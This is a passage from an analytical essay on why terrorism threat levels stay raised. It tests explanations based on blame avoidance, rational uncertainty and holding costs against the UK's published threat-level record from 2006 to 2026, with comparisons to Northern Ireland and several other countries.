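| 4 and 1 | 5.5 months | 11.1 months |
| 2 and 1 | 8.3 months | 16.6 months |
| 2 and 0.5 | 11.1 months | 22.2 months |
| 1 and 0.25 | 22.2 months | 44.4 months |

Rare attacks require the longest waits, because a quiet month is normal whether or not the danger is high. This is a problem for the defence of slow lowering, since officials most want to justify patience when the attacks are rare and terrible. If an attack is expected once in 10 years when the danger is high and once in 40 when it is low, offsetting the evidence from a single attack would take about 18 years of quiet. Quiet is then practically useless as evidence, and analysts have to rely on what they know about the groups that might attack.

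For more frequent attacks, analysts can spread their belief over several possible rates. Bayraktar and colleagues give the new rate a probability distribution, which past data or expert opinion could supply. They argue that this is realistic, because a good alarm sounds before many events have occurred at the new rate. The same method can be used for lowering the alert level. Suppose analysts also consider a rate of 6 attacks a year. Compared with a rate of 0.5, six months without an attack divide the odds on 6 a year by about 16, but the odds on 2 a year by only about 2. This difference is a reason to come down from the top tier soon and stay longer at the one below.

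The assumption that attacks arrive independently may be wrong too. In July 2005, a second group tried to bomb London two weeks after the first. If attacks tend to cluster, the danger is highest just after an attack, and getting through those weeks safely is stronger evidence that the threat has fallen than an ordinary quiet month. A calculation that assumes a constant rate of attacks would then keep the alert level up for too long.

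None of this justifies holding the alert level indefinitely. Uncertainty about the rates gives the agency a range of possible dates for lowering the level instead of a single date, but it can still state its assumptions and when they would imply a reduction.

### If the attackers are watching

Unlike a volcano, a terrorist can see the alert level and delay an attack. Bakshi and Pinker (2018), in *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, modelled a government and an attacker who may put off an attack while a warning is in force. They found that the prospect of false alarms can lead either to long periods of warning or to more attacks at lower warning levels, even with no "political gamesmanship or incompetence". A long warning period is therefore not in itself evidence of bad motives.

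Their model also gives a reason to distrust attack counts, because it can produce fewer attacks when terrorists become readier to strike. If something similar happens in reality, an analyst who takes every quiet month as a sign of safety could lower their estimate of the threat while it is rising.

Silence is sometimes a sign of danger. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) applied Bayes' rule to the ten days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. US listeners picked up no signals they could attribute to the Japanese carriers after 26 November, and several of their reports noted no sign of the fleet moving. But earlier that year, two American commanders had warned that a fast raiding force might reach Hawaii undetected, and a force on such a mission would keep its radios off. Blum and Paté-Cornell concluded that the silence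 carried considerable information, which analysts misread at the time. For terrorism, a drop in intercepted messages should therefore lower the alert level only if plotters close to an attack would have kept talking.

Attackers' ability to adapt is a stronger reason to distrust a quiet period than to delay lowering the level. If attackers are holding off until the level falls, another year at the higher level costs £120 million in the earlier example and teaches analysts nothing. The delay is worth paying for if the police catch the plotters in the meantime, or if the group loses money, members or interest. Officials should therefore look for signs of a reduced threat that attackers could not create just by waiting, such as arrests or the loss of a bomb-maker.

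They could also make the level less useful to attackers. Research by Kyle Hunt, a management scientist at the University at Buffalo, found that announcing new defences may help attackers work out which places are guarded and how (Richter, 2025). An unannounced change in patrols gives them less information. Pinker (2007) points out in *An Analysis of Short-Term Responses to Threats of Terrorism* that warnings are cheap but lose effectiveness through false alarms, while trained guards can stop an attack but are expensive and have to be in the right place. Bakshi and Pinker recommend making decisions about warnings and guards independently. An agency that did so could withdraw guards from one station at a time without changing the public level, and attackers who waited for the official announcement would learn little about where the guards had gone.

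## The view that levels follow the threat and the cost of holding them

Proponents of the third view doubt that alert levels generally come down late, which is a premise of both earlier explanations. They argue that a level stays up for as long as the danger justifies the burden, that some dangers last for years, and that critics mistake a long danger for a reluctance to stand down.

The best-known defenders of this view are Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, the legal scholars who complained that nobody had found a mechanism behind the supposed ratchet in executive power. They wrote about detention, searches and surveillance after September 2001, so their argument needs some adapting to apply to alert levels.

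### What would have to jam

The academic blog Crooked Timber (2010) points out that a real ratchet can't be moved back without breaking it. Ordinary politics doesn't obviously work like that. A legislature that grants a power by majority vote can withdraw it the same way, and JTAC can lower the UK's threat level without a vote.

Posner and Vermeule also think that ratchet theories implausibly assume that the people who consent to emergency measures are fooled every time. If powers granted in a crisis never came back, legislators ought to notice after the first crisis or two and demand stricter terms in the next.

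Some scholars instead see a "libertarian ratchet", in which each war leaves Americans with more respect for civil rights than before. *Justifying Wartime Limits on Civil Rights and Liberties* (2013) summarises the usual account, in which the public backs presidents who violate liberties in wartime, later feels remorse, and grants rights generously. Posner and Vermeule reject this ratchet too. Both camps can find examples in the same few years. Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918 within three years, but the Espionage Act of 1917, which the Sedition Act had amended, is still law.

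A lasting change after an emergency may also have a cause other than the emergency. *The Scope of Deference* (Opinio Juris, 2007) imagines a scale from 0, government by the executive alone, to 100, government by the legislature alone. Suppose a country sits at 50 in normal times and drops to 20 in an emergency. The piece defends 20 only "for the duration of the emergency". But if weapons are becoming cheaper and more destructive, the best peacetime setting may fall from 50 to 40, and if foreign extremism fades, it may rise above 50. A country that returns to 40 looks as if it has ratcheted, even if the emergency itself had no lasting effect.

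Tighter rules may also outlast an emergency because they correct a mistake that it exposed. In *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) point out that airline security before September 2001 assumed that hijackers would not kill themselves and could not fly a plane. The attacks disproved both assumptions and showed that better security could save thousands of lives rather than hundreds. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet, whom they were answering, had suggested that officials may have wanted the powers all along and that the attacks removed the political obstacles, which would also explain why a measure survives.

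Vermeule (2008) grants that executives usually gain authority after an attack, but proposes a better benchmark for judging that gain, namely the authority rational legislators would give them. For an alert level, the equivalent benchmark is the level the danger warrants. Comparing the alert level with the level before the attack is much easier but much less informative.

### Where the critics find a catch

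The most damaging of the civil-liberties scholars' replies concerns the word "duration". Terrorism, unlike a war, has no surrender or treaty to mark its end. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) expects attacks to recur indefinitely and fears that each will bring more repressive laws. If the next attack comes before the last set of measures has lapsed, a promise to restore normal rules afterwards is worth very little. Ackerman therefore wants constitutional rules for emergencies settled in advance. The post on Opinio Juris argues for general standards instead, because nobody can foresee the next emergency and rules written now will fit it badly.

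Oren Gross, another legal scholar, argued in 2003 that the line between emergency and normality is unreliable, since exceptional measures pass into ordinary law and become the starting point for the next crisis. He proposed that officials who believe they must break the law in a catastrophe should do so openly and let the public judge them afterwards, so that the law itself does not change. The underlying objection, as Bradley (2013) states it, is that governments may exploit a perceived emergency to increase their power, and that the precedents they set may distort the law in calmer times.

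Precedent is a plausible reason for laws to stay in place, because lawyers cite old cases. It is a weaker reason for alert levels to stay high, since a period at Severe in one year does not oblige analysts to choose Severe in the next.

The mechanism in Israel is easier to apply to alert levels. The country's state of emergency dates from 1948, and according to *Permanent Emergency*, one justification for extending it is to preserve directives that would all lapse if it ended. An alert level could become hard to lower for the same reason if enough budgets, contracts and legal powers came to depend on it. The UK has avoided some of this by keeping its protective measures and much of its security funding separate from the threat level.

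Austen Givens gives further possible explanations for why anti-terrorism laws persist in the Harvard National Security Journal's *The NSA Surveillance Controversy* (2013). One is that politicians fear being the person who "turned off the alarm system" a week before an attack, which is also Schneier's argument. Another is that agencies would lose staff and money if the laws were rolled back. But his first explanation is that the laws stay because they work, which isn't a ratchet in any objectionable sense. He doesn't say how to distinguish this case from the others.

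Posner and Vermeule rely mainly on voters to stop a leader from holding on to emergency powers. In a passage from their later book *The Executive Unbound*, quoted in a Mises Institute review, they say that the public would distrust an emergency that "publicly observable events" did not justify. That check is weaker for terrorism levels, which rest largely on secret intelligence, so voters can't see whether a level should have been lowered from Severe to Substantial.

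Courts are another possible check. Vermeule's *Holmes on Emergencies* (2008) says the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes treated the existence and duration of an emergency as questions of fact, which allows a court to end a measure once the facts have changed. That works only if judges are willing to examine the facts. *Manufactured Emergencies* urges them to stop deferring when officials have grossly exaggerated the severity or length of an emergency, and concedes that this would be a change from current practice. Courts have even less to examine when a threat level doesn't require anyone to do anything.

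Some critics grant that Posner and Vermeule have the stronger argument about mechanisms. Reviewing their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007) for the Brennan Center, a liberal law institute, one reviewer called their case against the ratchet cogent but expected many readers to come away queasy. The American Conservative was harsher about the idea that checks and balances would return "in full bloom" once the danger had passed. Posner and Vermeule have probably refuted a general law of ratchets but left open whether particular systems get stuck.

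### A danger that does not go away

The British government's account of its threat level contains no ratchet. When the level rose in April 2026, *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026) called JTAC's method an "independent, systematic, and rigorous process" based on the latest intelligence. It attributed the longer-term rise in danger to Islamist and extreme right-wing threats from individuals and small groups based in the UK, and a single police raid cannot end such threats.

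This is an institution's description of its own work, so it is weak evidence that the work is good. Independence from ministers also doesn't show that analysts lower levels on time. If the danger had been growing for months, it is a little suspicious that the level rose just after a stabbing. But the uncertainty argument provides an innocent explanation, since one attack can push an estimate over the threshold if it was already close.

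Still, a broad threat level might stay high even if officials lower it promptly when they can. According to MI5, the UK's national level has covered terrorism of every ideology since July 2019. If three independent threats are each serious a third of the time, and any one of them is enough to justify a high level, the level can be low only when all three are quiet, which happens (2/3)³ of the time, or about 30%. The level is therefore high about 70% of the time, although each threat is quiet two-thirds of the time. Critics who follow only one group of terrorists would see that group weaken and wonder why the level had not moved.

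### What it costs to stay up

Under the holding rule, a level is worth keeping while *p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*). An expensive level therefore needs a greater danger to justify it, and should come down sooner as the danger fades. If the monthly chance of attack starts at *p*₀ and halves every *H* months, it reaches the threshold after

*H* × log₂(*p*₀ × *r* × *L* / *c*) months.

Doubling the holding cost shortens the spell by exactly one halving time, *H*, if the level was originally worth holding for at least that long.

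In the earlier example, the measures are worth £400 million against one attack. If the chance of attack starts at 20% a month and halves every two months, a level that costs £40 million a month should come down after two months. A level that costs £10 million a month should come down after six months, and one that costs £1 million after between 12 and 13. If the chance instead settles at 1% a month, the £10 million level should still come down after a little over seven months, but the rule would keep the £1 million level in place indefinitely, because the chance never falls to its threshold of 0.25%.

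The costs in this calculation are the extra costs of one tier over the tier below, which can be small, as in the UK's middle tiers. MI5 says that threat levels don't in themselves require any specific response from the public, and police guidance attaches the same response level to Substantial and Severe. Lowering the level from Severe to Substantial therefore saves very little. Someone still has to prepare the case for it and explain it to the press, so officials would have little reason to hurry even if they had no fear of blame.

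Authorities do seem to lift measures quickly when they are expensive to maintain. The United States grounded civil aviation on 11 September 2001 and began to let airliners fly again two days later, long before anyone could be sure that there were no more hijackers. In April 2010, volcanic ash from Iceland closed much of Europe's airspace for about six days. The volcano was still erupting when flights resumed, after regulators agreed that aircraft could safely fly through low concentrations of ash. The UK's period at Critical in May 2017, when soldiers guarded public sites, lasted four days.

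France is a difficult case for this view. It put soldiers on its streets after the attacks of January 2015, and they were still patrolling a decade later. A defender of the view can answer that soldiers are paid wherever they are posted, so the patrols cost the state less than they appear to. That may be true, but the cost of holding a measure has to be estimated before seeing how long it lasted, because otherwise the estimate can be adjusted to fit any outcome.

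Short spells at the top tier are also weaker evidence for the cost view than they seem. Critical means that an attack is highly likely in the near future, and an imminent plot usually ends soon, in arrests or in an attack, so these spells would be short even if staying at Critical cost nothing. A better test would compare measures that were introduced for the same threat but differ greatly in cost, to see whether the more expensive ones were lifted first.

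It also matters who bears the cost. Airlines and finance ministries notice a grounded fleet within hours and complain to people who can act. The time passengers lose in a security queue appears in no department's budget. If levels respond only to the costs officials feel, they will fall quickly when the burden lands on a ministry or a powerful industry and slowly when it is spread over millions of travellers. In the terms used earlier, such levels follow *h*, the official's own cost, instead of *c*, the cost to everyone. That would confirm that holding costs matter, but it would not show that levels come down when they should.

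### The alerts nobody remembers

People who write about ratchets naturally write about systems that got stuck. For example, the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Our national non-emergencies, or A Panegyric to Orwell*, a libertarian law firm's attack on presidential emergency declarations, counted 51 US national emergencies in effect but left out every emergency that had ended.

Even an accurate count of the alerts in force makes alerts seem more persistent than they are. Suppose that 100 alerts begin, of which 90 last one month and ten last three years. The short ones account for 90 months of alert and the long ones for 360. On an average day, 80% of the alerts in force (360 of 450 alert-months) will therefore be long ones, although 90% of all alerts end within a month.

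News coverage adds to the distortion, since American television gave far more time to rises in the alert level than to falls. According to MI5's list, the UK raised its level to Severe in November 2020 and again in November 2021, and lowered it each time after about three months. Someone who remembers only the two increases would probably guess that the level stayed high for longer.

Selective examples can also favour Posner and Vermeule's view. Their supporters can pick measures that were repealed, just as their opponents can pick measures that survived. A stuck system may also drop out of the sample when a government abolishes it, as DHS did with its colour scale in 2011. Researchers can avoid these biases by choosing systems before looking at their histories and then counting every spell. Ongoing spells should be included, with their length so far treated as a minimum.

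### What each explanation predicts

| | Officials avoid blame | Slow lowering is rational | Levels follow threat and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spells | Long wherever a lower level would sound like reassurance; shorter where the next level down still warns of attack | Longer after several attacks, and where guards hide the evidence; shorter after arrests | Short at expensive tiers, long at cheap middle ones |
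| What moves a level up | Public events, even ones that tell analysts little | Evidence, in proportion to how much it changes the estimate | A change in the danger, with or without a public event |
| What brings it down | Someone else sharing the responsibility | Enough quiet, or better intelligence | A fall in the danger, or a rise in the cost of holding |
| Effect of an expiry date | Large if the level lapses without a signature; small if a named official must refuse to renew it | Small, because officials renew until the evidence is in; an early lapse does harm | Small for expensive levels, which fall before the date; larger for cheap ones that nobody had bothered to review |

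All three explanations allow a short spell at Critical, because Severe still sounds alarming, because the police may have arrested the plotters, and because soldiers are expensive. A long spell at a cheap middle tier doesn't distinguish between them either. The most useful cases are levels that burden the public heavily but officials very little, in places where someone outside the agency can measure the danger. If such a level stays up long after the danger has fallen, and comes down as soon as another body takes over the decision, the blame explanation is hard to reject. If it comes down only when new evidence arrives, regardless of who is in charge, the analysts were probably waiting for that evidence.

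## What the record of national terrorism levels shows

The UK government has published every change to its national terrorism level since 1 August 2006, so its record is a good first test of these predictions. Anyone can see how long each level lasted, what happened just before it changed, and what reasons officials gave.

### Twenty years of UK levels

In MI5's definitions of the five levels, an attack is highly unlikely at Low, possible but not likely at Moderate, likely at Substantial, highly likely at Severe, and highly likely in the near future at Critical.

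The names of the levels have stayed the same since 2006, but their definitions have changed. In her statement *Terrorism*, Home Secretary Theresa May (2011) described Substantial as "a strong possibility" of attack, but by 2019 it meant that an attack was "likely". In 2017, Critical meant that officials expected an attack imminently. The national level covered only international terrorism until July 2019. Substantial may therefore not have meant quite the same danger in 2012 as it did in 2022.

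| From | Level | Days | What had just happened, or the reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Aug 2006 | Severe | 9 | Publication began |
| 10 Aug 2006 | Critical | 3 | Police broke up the airliner plot |
| 13 Aug 2006 | Severe | 321 | Three days had passed since the arrests |
| 30 Jun 2007 | Critical | 4 | Car bombs in London, attack on Glasgow Airport |
| 4 Jul 2007 | Severe | 747 | Four days had passed since the Glasgow attack |
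| 20 Jul 2009 | Substantial | 186 | No reason given |
| 22 Jan 2010 | Severe | 535 | No single cause given |
| 11 Jul 2011 | Substantial | 1,145 | No specific reason given |
| 29 Aug 2014 | Severe | 998 | No attack, and no sign that one was imminent |
| 23 May 2017 | Critical | 4 | Manchester Arena bombing the night before |
| 27 May 2017 | Severe | 111 | Eleven suspects in custody |
| 15 Sep 2017 | Critical | 2 | Parsons Green bomb that morning |
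| 17 Sep 2017 | Severe | 778 | Good progress in the police investigation |
| 4 Nov 2019 | Substantial | 365 | No specific reason given |
| 3 Nov 2020 | Severe | 93 | Shootings in Vienna the night before |
| 4 Feb 2021 | Substantial | 284 | Fewer attacks in Europe |
| 15 Nov 2021 | Severe | 86 | Liverpool bombing the day before |
| 9 Feb 2022 | Substantial | 1,541 | Threat similar to that before the 2021 attacks |
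| 30 Apr 2026 | Severe | 215 by 1 Dec 2026 | Golders Green stabbing the day before |

By 1 December 2026, the UK had spent 3,893 days at Severe (52%), 3,521 at Substantial (47%) and 13 at Critical. JTAC had never used Moderate or Low. It had raised the level nine times and lowered it nine times. The two counts had to be equal because every change was one step and the record begins and ends at Severe.

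Because the spells at Critical were short, the national level has in practice alternated between two settings, Substantial and "Severe or above". Before 2026 there were five spells at Severe or above, lasting an average of 738 days, and five at Substantial, lasting an average of 704. The true average for the higher setting is somewhat longer, since the level was already at Severe when publication began. The longest spell at Severe or above lasted 1,893 days, from August 2014 to November 2019. The longest spell at any single level was at Substantial, from February 2022 to April 2026.

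These lengths alone give no sign that the level was harder to lower than to raise. But two or three long spells largely determine both averages, and how long a level should last depends on the danger.

### What pushed the level up

Seven of the nine raises came within about a day of a public event. Six followed attacks or attempted attacks, including the attack in Vienna, and the other, in August 2006, came with the arrests over the airliner plot.

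The exceptions were the raises of January 2010 and August 2014. In 2010 the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, said he had no intelligence that an attack was imminent and would not point to any single incident. According to *UK Terror Attack 'Highly Likely'*, a report on Antiwar.com, most people linked the change to the failed bombing of an airliner over Detroit four weeks earlier. The 2014 raise came as Islamic State was gaining ground in Syria and Iraq, and the Home Secretary at the time also said that no intelligence suggested an imminent attack.

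Of at least eight attacks in the UK while the level was at Substantial, only the Liverpool bombing and the Golders Green stabbing led to an immediate rise. JTAC did not raise the level in the days after terrorists murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013, killed two people at Fishmongers' Hall in London in November 2019, stabbed people in Streatham and killed three in Reading in 2020, murdered the MP Sir David Amess in October 2021, or attacked a synagogue in Manchester in October 2025. A list of raises leaves out these attacks, which makes the system look as if it reacts to headlines, as the blame explanation predicts.

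The Fishmongers' Hall attack is the most telling case because it came 25 days after JTAC had lowered the level. Officials who feared blame had a strong reason to raise it again at once, but JTAC left it at Substantial for another eleven months.

The November 2020 increase fits the blame explanation better. An attack in Austria prompted it, and the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, called the change a "precautionary measure" that was not based on any specific threat. PoliticsHome's *The UK Terror Threat Has Been Lowered From “Severe” To “Substantial”* repeated those words three months later, when JTAC lowered the level. Raising the level without a specific threat has little downside for JTAC and protects it from blame if an attack follows. However, an official trying only to avoid blame would have kept the level up for longer than 93 days.

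JTAC may also have overreacted in November 2021. The government's announcement, *UK terrorism threat level raised to SEVERE* (2021), attributed the rise to two incidents in a month, the murder of Amess and the Liverpool bombing. Patel (2022), in *Security Update*, told Parliament that when JTAC reversed the change, it judged that "despite these two attacks" the threat was consistent with what it had been before them. This wording suggests that the attacks had revealed less than analysts first thought, in which case the level should probably not have gone up, though it is also possible that the threat rose and then fell back.

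Spells at Severe were much shorter when a particular attack had prompted them. JTAC reversed the rises of 2020 and 2021 after about three months each. The rises of 2010 and 2014, which no attack in the UK had prompted, lasted about 18 months and more than five years respectively. After an attack, analysts know roughly what to look for, such as accomplices or copycats, and can say when they have stopped finding them, whereas the growth of a movement like Islamic State has no such end point.

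### What brought it down

Officials gave better explanations for ending short spells at a raised level than for ending long ones. When the level came down from Critical in May 2017, the Prime Minister cited a great deal of police activity and 11 suspects in custody. For the September 2017 reduction, the Home Secretary cited good progress by the police. When the level fell in February 2021, Patel (2021), in *Security Update*, cited a "significant reduction in the momentum of attacks in Europe" since the previous autumn.

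By contrast, the reductions of 2009, 2011 and 2019 ended long stretches at Severe or above, and the public learned almost nothing about the reasons for their timing. The 2009 announcement gave no reasons, according to *Britain lowers terror threat level*, a New York Times report in Deccan Herald. In a television interview the day before, Johnson had said that swine flu had overtaken terrorism "as a threat to this country".

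In 2011, May said only that JTAC had considered factors such as capability, intent and timescale. In *CONTEST*, a separate statement that day on the government's counter-terrorism strategy, May (2011) described al-Qaida as weaker than at any time since September 2001. But in a speech the same day, she said the change of level "does not mean the overall threat we face has fallen". openDemocracy's *Keep Calm and Carry On…*, which quotes the speech, called the system confused and confusing. It seems unclear what the level measures if it can fall when the overall threat has not.

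Priti Patel (2019), in *Monday 4th November 2019*, a record of that day's written statements to Parliament, announced the end of the five-year stretch without giving a specific reason either. She said that JTAC formally reviews the level every six months. If it was already doing so in 2014, its analysts reviewed the level about ten times during those five years and left it at Severe or above each time. They lowered the level less than six months after each of the rises of 2020 and 2021, so the review timetable cannot explain why they kept it high for so long before 2019.

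Ministers attached a warning to nearly every reduction, as Johnson did in 2009. This strongly suggests that ministers worry about blame, but it does little to show that levels stayed up too long, because JTAC had lowered them anyway.

### Golders Green and the six-month horizon

A man stabbed people in Golders Green on 29 April 2026, and JTAC completed a review the next day. The Security Minister reported the result in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee before the public announcement (Jarvis, 2026, *UK National Threat Level*). The Home Office cited the longer-term rise in Islamist and extreme right-wing threats, arson attacks on Jewish targets in London, and threats linked to foreign states. It promised fast-tracked legislation, including new powers to ban the activities of state-backed organisations that threaten national security. The announcement did not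 tie those powers to the threat level, so they could easily remain in force after the level falls.

The same announcement said that Severe meant an attack was highly likely "in the next six months". Jarvis's letter and the Home Secretary's own statement gave no time frame, and neither did a second government text, *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE*, published the following day.

"Highly likely" means very little without a time period. A four-in-five chance of an attack over six months is about 23% a month, but over two years it is only 6.5% a month. An official applying the holding rule could keep the level up in the first case and lower it in the second, using the same definition of Severe.

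A stated period also lets outsiders check the forecasts. Before the latest rise, the UK had spent a total of 20 half-years at Severe. If the six-month definition had applied throughout and "highly likely" meant four in five, about 16 of those half-years should have contained an attack. Anyone checking would still have to decide whether a plot the police foiled counts as an attack, because the public definitions do not specify this.

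Six months without an attack would be only limited evidence that the threat level was too high. Suppose Severe means an 80% chance of an attack within six months and Substantial means 60%. The chance of no attack in that time would then be 20% at Severe and 40% at Substantial, so an attack-free six months would halve the odds that Severe was the right level. That might be enough to lower the level if the assessed threat had been just above the threshold for Severe, but it would be weak grounds for doing so if the threat had been well above it.

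The six months ended on 30 October 2026, apparently without any public statement. In November, London Loves Business' *US warns of 'little or no warning' for potential terror attacks* gave the level as Severe. It was still Severe in early December, according to Vesti.bg's *Лондон предупреди за терористична заплаха в България и още 40 държави*, a Bulgarian report on British travel advice.

The six months was the period the forecast covered, and if analysts renew the forecast each day, the end of that period keeps moving. JTAC had not promised to do anything on 30 October, whereas an expiry clause would have required a decision. A member of the public could easily have taken that date as a deadline for lowering the level or explaining why it had not come down.

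JTAC had reasons to keep the level up. On 20 September police arrested two men in Manchester over a suspected plot to target the city's Jewish community, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Counter Terrorism Policing arrests in Manchester* (2026). A week later police arrested five men after reports of three vehicles heading towards RAF Fairford, an airbase in Gloucestershire, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Update on RAF Fairford investigation* (2026). These were suspicions, and neither case had reached court at the time. On 13 October the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, said the most marked trend of the past year was a rise in cases where anti-immigration and anti-Muslim grievances were turning into terrorist intent, according to Anadolu's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*.

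By 1 December the spell had lasted more than twice as long as either spell that followed the Vienna and Liverpool attacks. This fits the earlier pattern. Although an attack prompted this rise, officials attributed it mainly to a broad trend, which arrests cannot end, rather than to the attack itself.

### Northern Ireland

MI5, rather than JTAC, sets a separate level for terrorism related to Northern Ireland. The level for Northern Ireland itself was Severe when the government first published it on 24 September 2010, and it stayed there until 22 March 2022. That period of 4,197 days, or eleven and a half years, is more than twice as long as any at Severe or above in the national record.

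MI5's *Threat level for Northern Ireland related terrorism in Northern Ireland reduced* (2024) appears on a page with earlier announcements, including one from 2022 in which the Northern Ireland Secretary credited that year's reduction to "hard won gains over the past decade" by MI5 and the police. If the gains built up over ten years, the danger must have been falling long before the level did. The danger may have started so far above the threshold that it took a decade to fall below it, or the level may have been out of date for years. The published record doesn't show which, because the level stayed the same for the whole period.

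The Secretary also called the change a testament to the government's commitment to the peace process. Politicians can evidently get some credit for a lower level when it counts as proof that a policy has worked. Ministers have rarely had that chance with reductions in the national level.

Eleven months after the reduction, gunmen shot and seriously wounded John Caldwell, a senior detective, in Omagh. MI5 raised the level to Severe about five weeks later, on 28 March 2023. It lowered the level again after 344 days, on 6 March 2024, which suggests the shooting had not made it afraid to do so. The level was still Substantial in June 2026, according to a copy of the government's page *Terrorism and national emergencies* archived that month.

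A third series covered the threat to Great Britain from Northern Irish groups. The level began at Substantial in September 2010, fell to Moderate in October 2012, rose to Substantial in May 2016 and fell to Moderate again in March 2018. It was at Moderate for 1,804 of the 3,224 days (56%) before the new national level absorbed it in July 2019.

So British officials did tell the public for years that one kind of attack was "possible, but not likely". This was easier to say than it would be about terrorism in general, because the level for international terrorism was still Severe, as MI5 reminded readers when it announced the reduction of March 2018. If a bomb had gone off, officials could have pointed to that warning, at least until the police knew who had planted it. Since 2019 Great Britain has had only one level, so officials would have no other warning to point to if an attack followed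 a reduction to Moderate.

### Whether the danger moved too

Outsiders need another measure of the danger to judge whether alert levels lag behind it. Arrests are a bad measure. Police made 3,867 terrorism-related arrests in the year to June 2026, but Arab News' *Palestine Action ban drives surge in UK terror-related arrests* reports that 3,630 of them concerned people expressing support for a protest group that the government had banned in July 2025. That leaves 237 arrests, so a chart of the total would suggest an enormous rise in danger when almost all of the increase came from a change in the law.

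Counts of foiled plots are a better test of whether levels follow the threat. When the national level came down in November 2019, Counter Terrorism Policing's *Terrorism threat level lowered to Substantial* (2019) reported that 24 plots had been thwarted since the Westminster attack of March 2017. That is about nine a year, nearly all while the level was at Severe. techUK's *MI5 Director General issues latest threat update*, a summary of an October 2025 speech, gives 19 late-stage attacks disrupted since the start of 2020, or a little over three a year. The level was at Substantial for more than 90% of that period. The rate of foiled plots fell by almost two-thirds between the two periods and the level was also lower, as we would expect if levels follow the threat.

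The same numbers help to explain why the level has never fallen to Moderate. If plots arrive independently at a rate of 19 in 70 months, the chance of at least one in any six months is about 80%. The rate would have to fall below 1.4 a year for that chance to drop below half. So if foiled plots count, Moderate's definition, "possible, but not likely", would have been false even in the quieter period, and the 80% chance could have justified Severe, a higher level than JTAC set. If only successful attacks count, the chance is smaller and the case for Moderate is stronger.

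These counts come from MI5 and the police, who may find more plots when they have more staff, and outsiders can't check what qualifies as "late-stage". The counts also leave out successful attacks, and the number of foiled plots matters less when one successful attack kills dozens.

The totals are also hard to reconcile with the official account of 2026. In October 2024, BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5* reported 43 late-stage plots foiled since 2017. The 24 plots from before November 2019 and the 19 since the start of 2020 also add up to 43, although that total runs a year later, to October 2025. If the definitions match, the authorities foiled hardly any late-stage plots in that extra year. Yet the government said in April 2026 that the threat had been "rising for some time". It may have been rising in ways this count does not cover, such as early investigations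 or successful attacks, but the public has no way to tell.

### Levels in other countries

Other governments have also lowered their levels, sometimes after many years. ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, lowered the national level from Probable to Possible in November 2022, eight years after the government raised it. The level returned to Probable in August 2024. ASIO's head, Mike Burgess, defined Probable as a greater than 50% chance of an attack, or of planning for one, in the next twelve months. The usual British definition of Severe gives no probability or time period and does not make clear whether planning counts.

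The Dutch counter-terrorism coordinator, the NCTV, kept its level at 4 out of 5 from March 2013 to December 2019. It then lowered the level to 3 for four years and raised it back to 4 in December 2023. Sweden's Security Service raised its level from 3 to 4 in August 2023, after public burnings of the Koran made the country a more prominent target, and lowered it in May 2025. An earlier increase, in November 2015, lasted less than four months.

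France's Vigipirate plan has three levels with measures attached directly to each, so they are closer to British response levels than to threat levels. The government moved to the highest level, *urgence attentat*, in October 2023 after a man killed a teacher in Arras. It lowered the level in January 2024 and raised it again in March, after gunmen attacked a concert hall in Moscow. The first period at the highest level lasted three months, while the UK has never stayed at Critical for more than four days. This suggests that the French use their highest level for a less immediate danger.

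The long periods at a raised level in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands all covered the years when Islamic State was strongest, and Britain and the Netherlands lowered their levels within five weeks of each other. Three agencies in different political systems are unlikely to have had the same domestic reasons for keeping their levels up in those years, so a shared danger is the simpler explanation. However, the agencies exchange intelligence and none would want to be the first to lower its level, so their decisions may not have been independent. Australia lowered its level three years after the others, either because the danger there lasted longer or because ASIO was slower to recognise that it had passed.

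### How the three explanations fare

The British record best fits the explanation that levels follow both the threat and the resources needed to hold them. The level that needs the most resources has been brief. In September 2017, soldiers took over guard duties so that more armed police could patrol the streets and the transport network, and ministers promised that the soldiers would return to their usual posts within days of the reduction. The middle levels have lasted for years, and moving between them takes few resources. After the reduction of July 2009, British Transport Police told officers in its *Weekly update for L Area* (2009) that it had no intention of altering policing procedures. The lower rate of foiled plots after 2019 also fits, although the counts come from the same agencies that set and use the level.

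The idea that slow lowering is a rational response to uncertainty fits only some periods of raised alert. JTAC lowered the level from Critical as soon as arrests gave it better evidence, and kept it at Severe for more than two years after the attacks of 2017. But the period that followed two attacks in the autumn of 2021 was slightly shorter than the one that followed attacks abroad in 2020, and it should have been longer if the idea were right. With so few periods to compare, this could be chance.

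Fear of blame explains less than Schneier's argument implies. JTAC kept the level at Substantial after most attacks, including one less than a month after a reduction. When the Northern Ireland level rose after an attack, MI5 lowered it again within a year. Fear of blame is still a plausible reason why the national level has never fallen to Moderate and why ministers say so little when it is lowered. It could also have prolonged the stretch from 2014 to 2019 by a year or two, but the published dates would not show this.

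JTAC's six-monthly reviews would be the best evidence on that point. If released after, say, ten years, they would show whether analysts kept the level at Severe because they thought the danger was still high, because they thought they needed more evidence, or because they worried about the consequences for them if they were wrong. RUSI reported in 2009 that each published level contains unpublished tiers. The history of those tiers could show whether, during a long spell at one level, the assessed danger was falling towards the threshold or had already crossed it.

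Researchers would also need a dated list of plots and attacks, compiled under a single definition by someone outside the agencies, and an estimate of what each level costs to maintain. They could then measure how long the level took to rise after the danger increased and how long it took to fall after the danger decreased. If the level were much slower to fall, they could check whether that delay shrank when new evidence arrived or only when someone else took responsibility for the decision.

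## Whether a level that stays high loses its effect

Some people see a high alert level as a sensible precaution, because they think another month at Severe does little harm and might help. Others think a warning loses its effect over time, so that after years at Severe nobody will be paying attention when an attack comes. The holding rule can't settle this disagreement, because it assumes that the benefit of the higher level stays the same however long the level is held.

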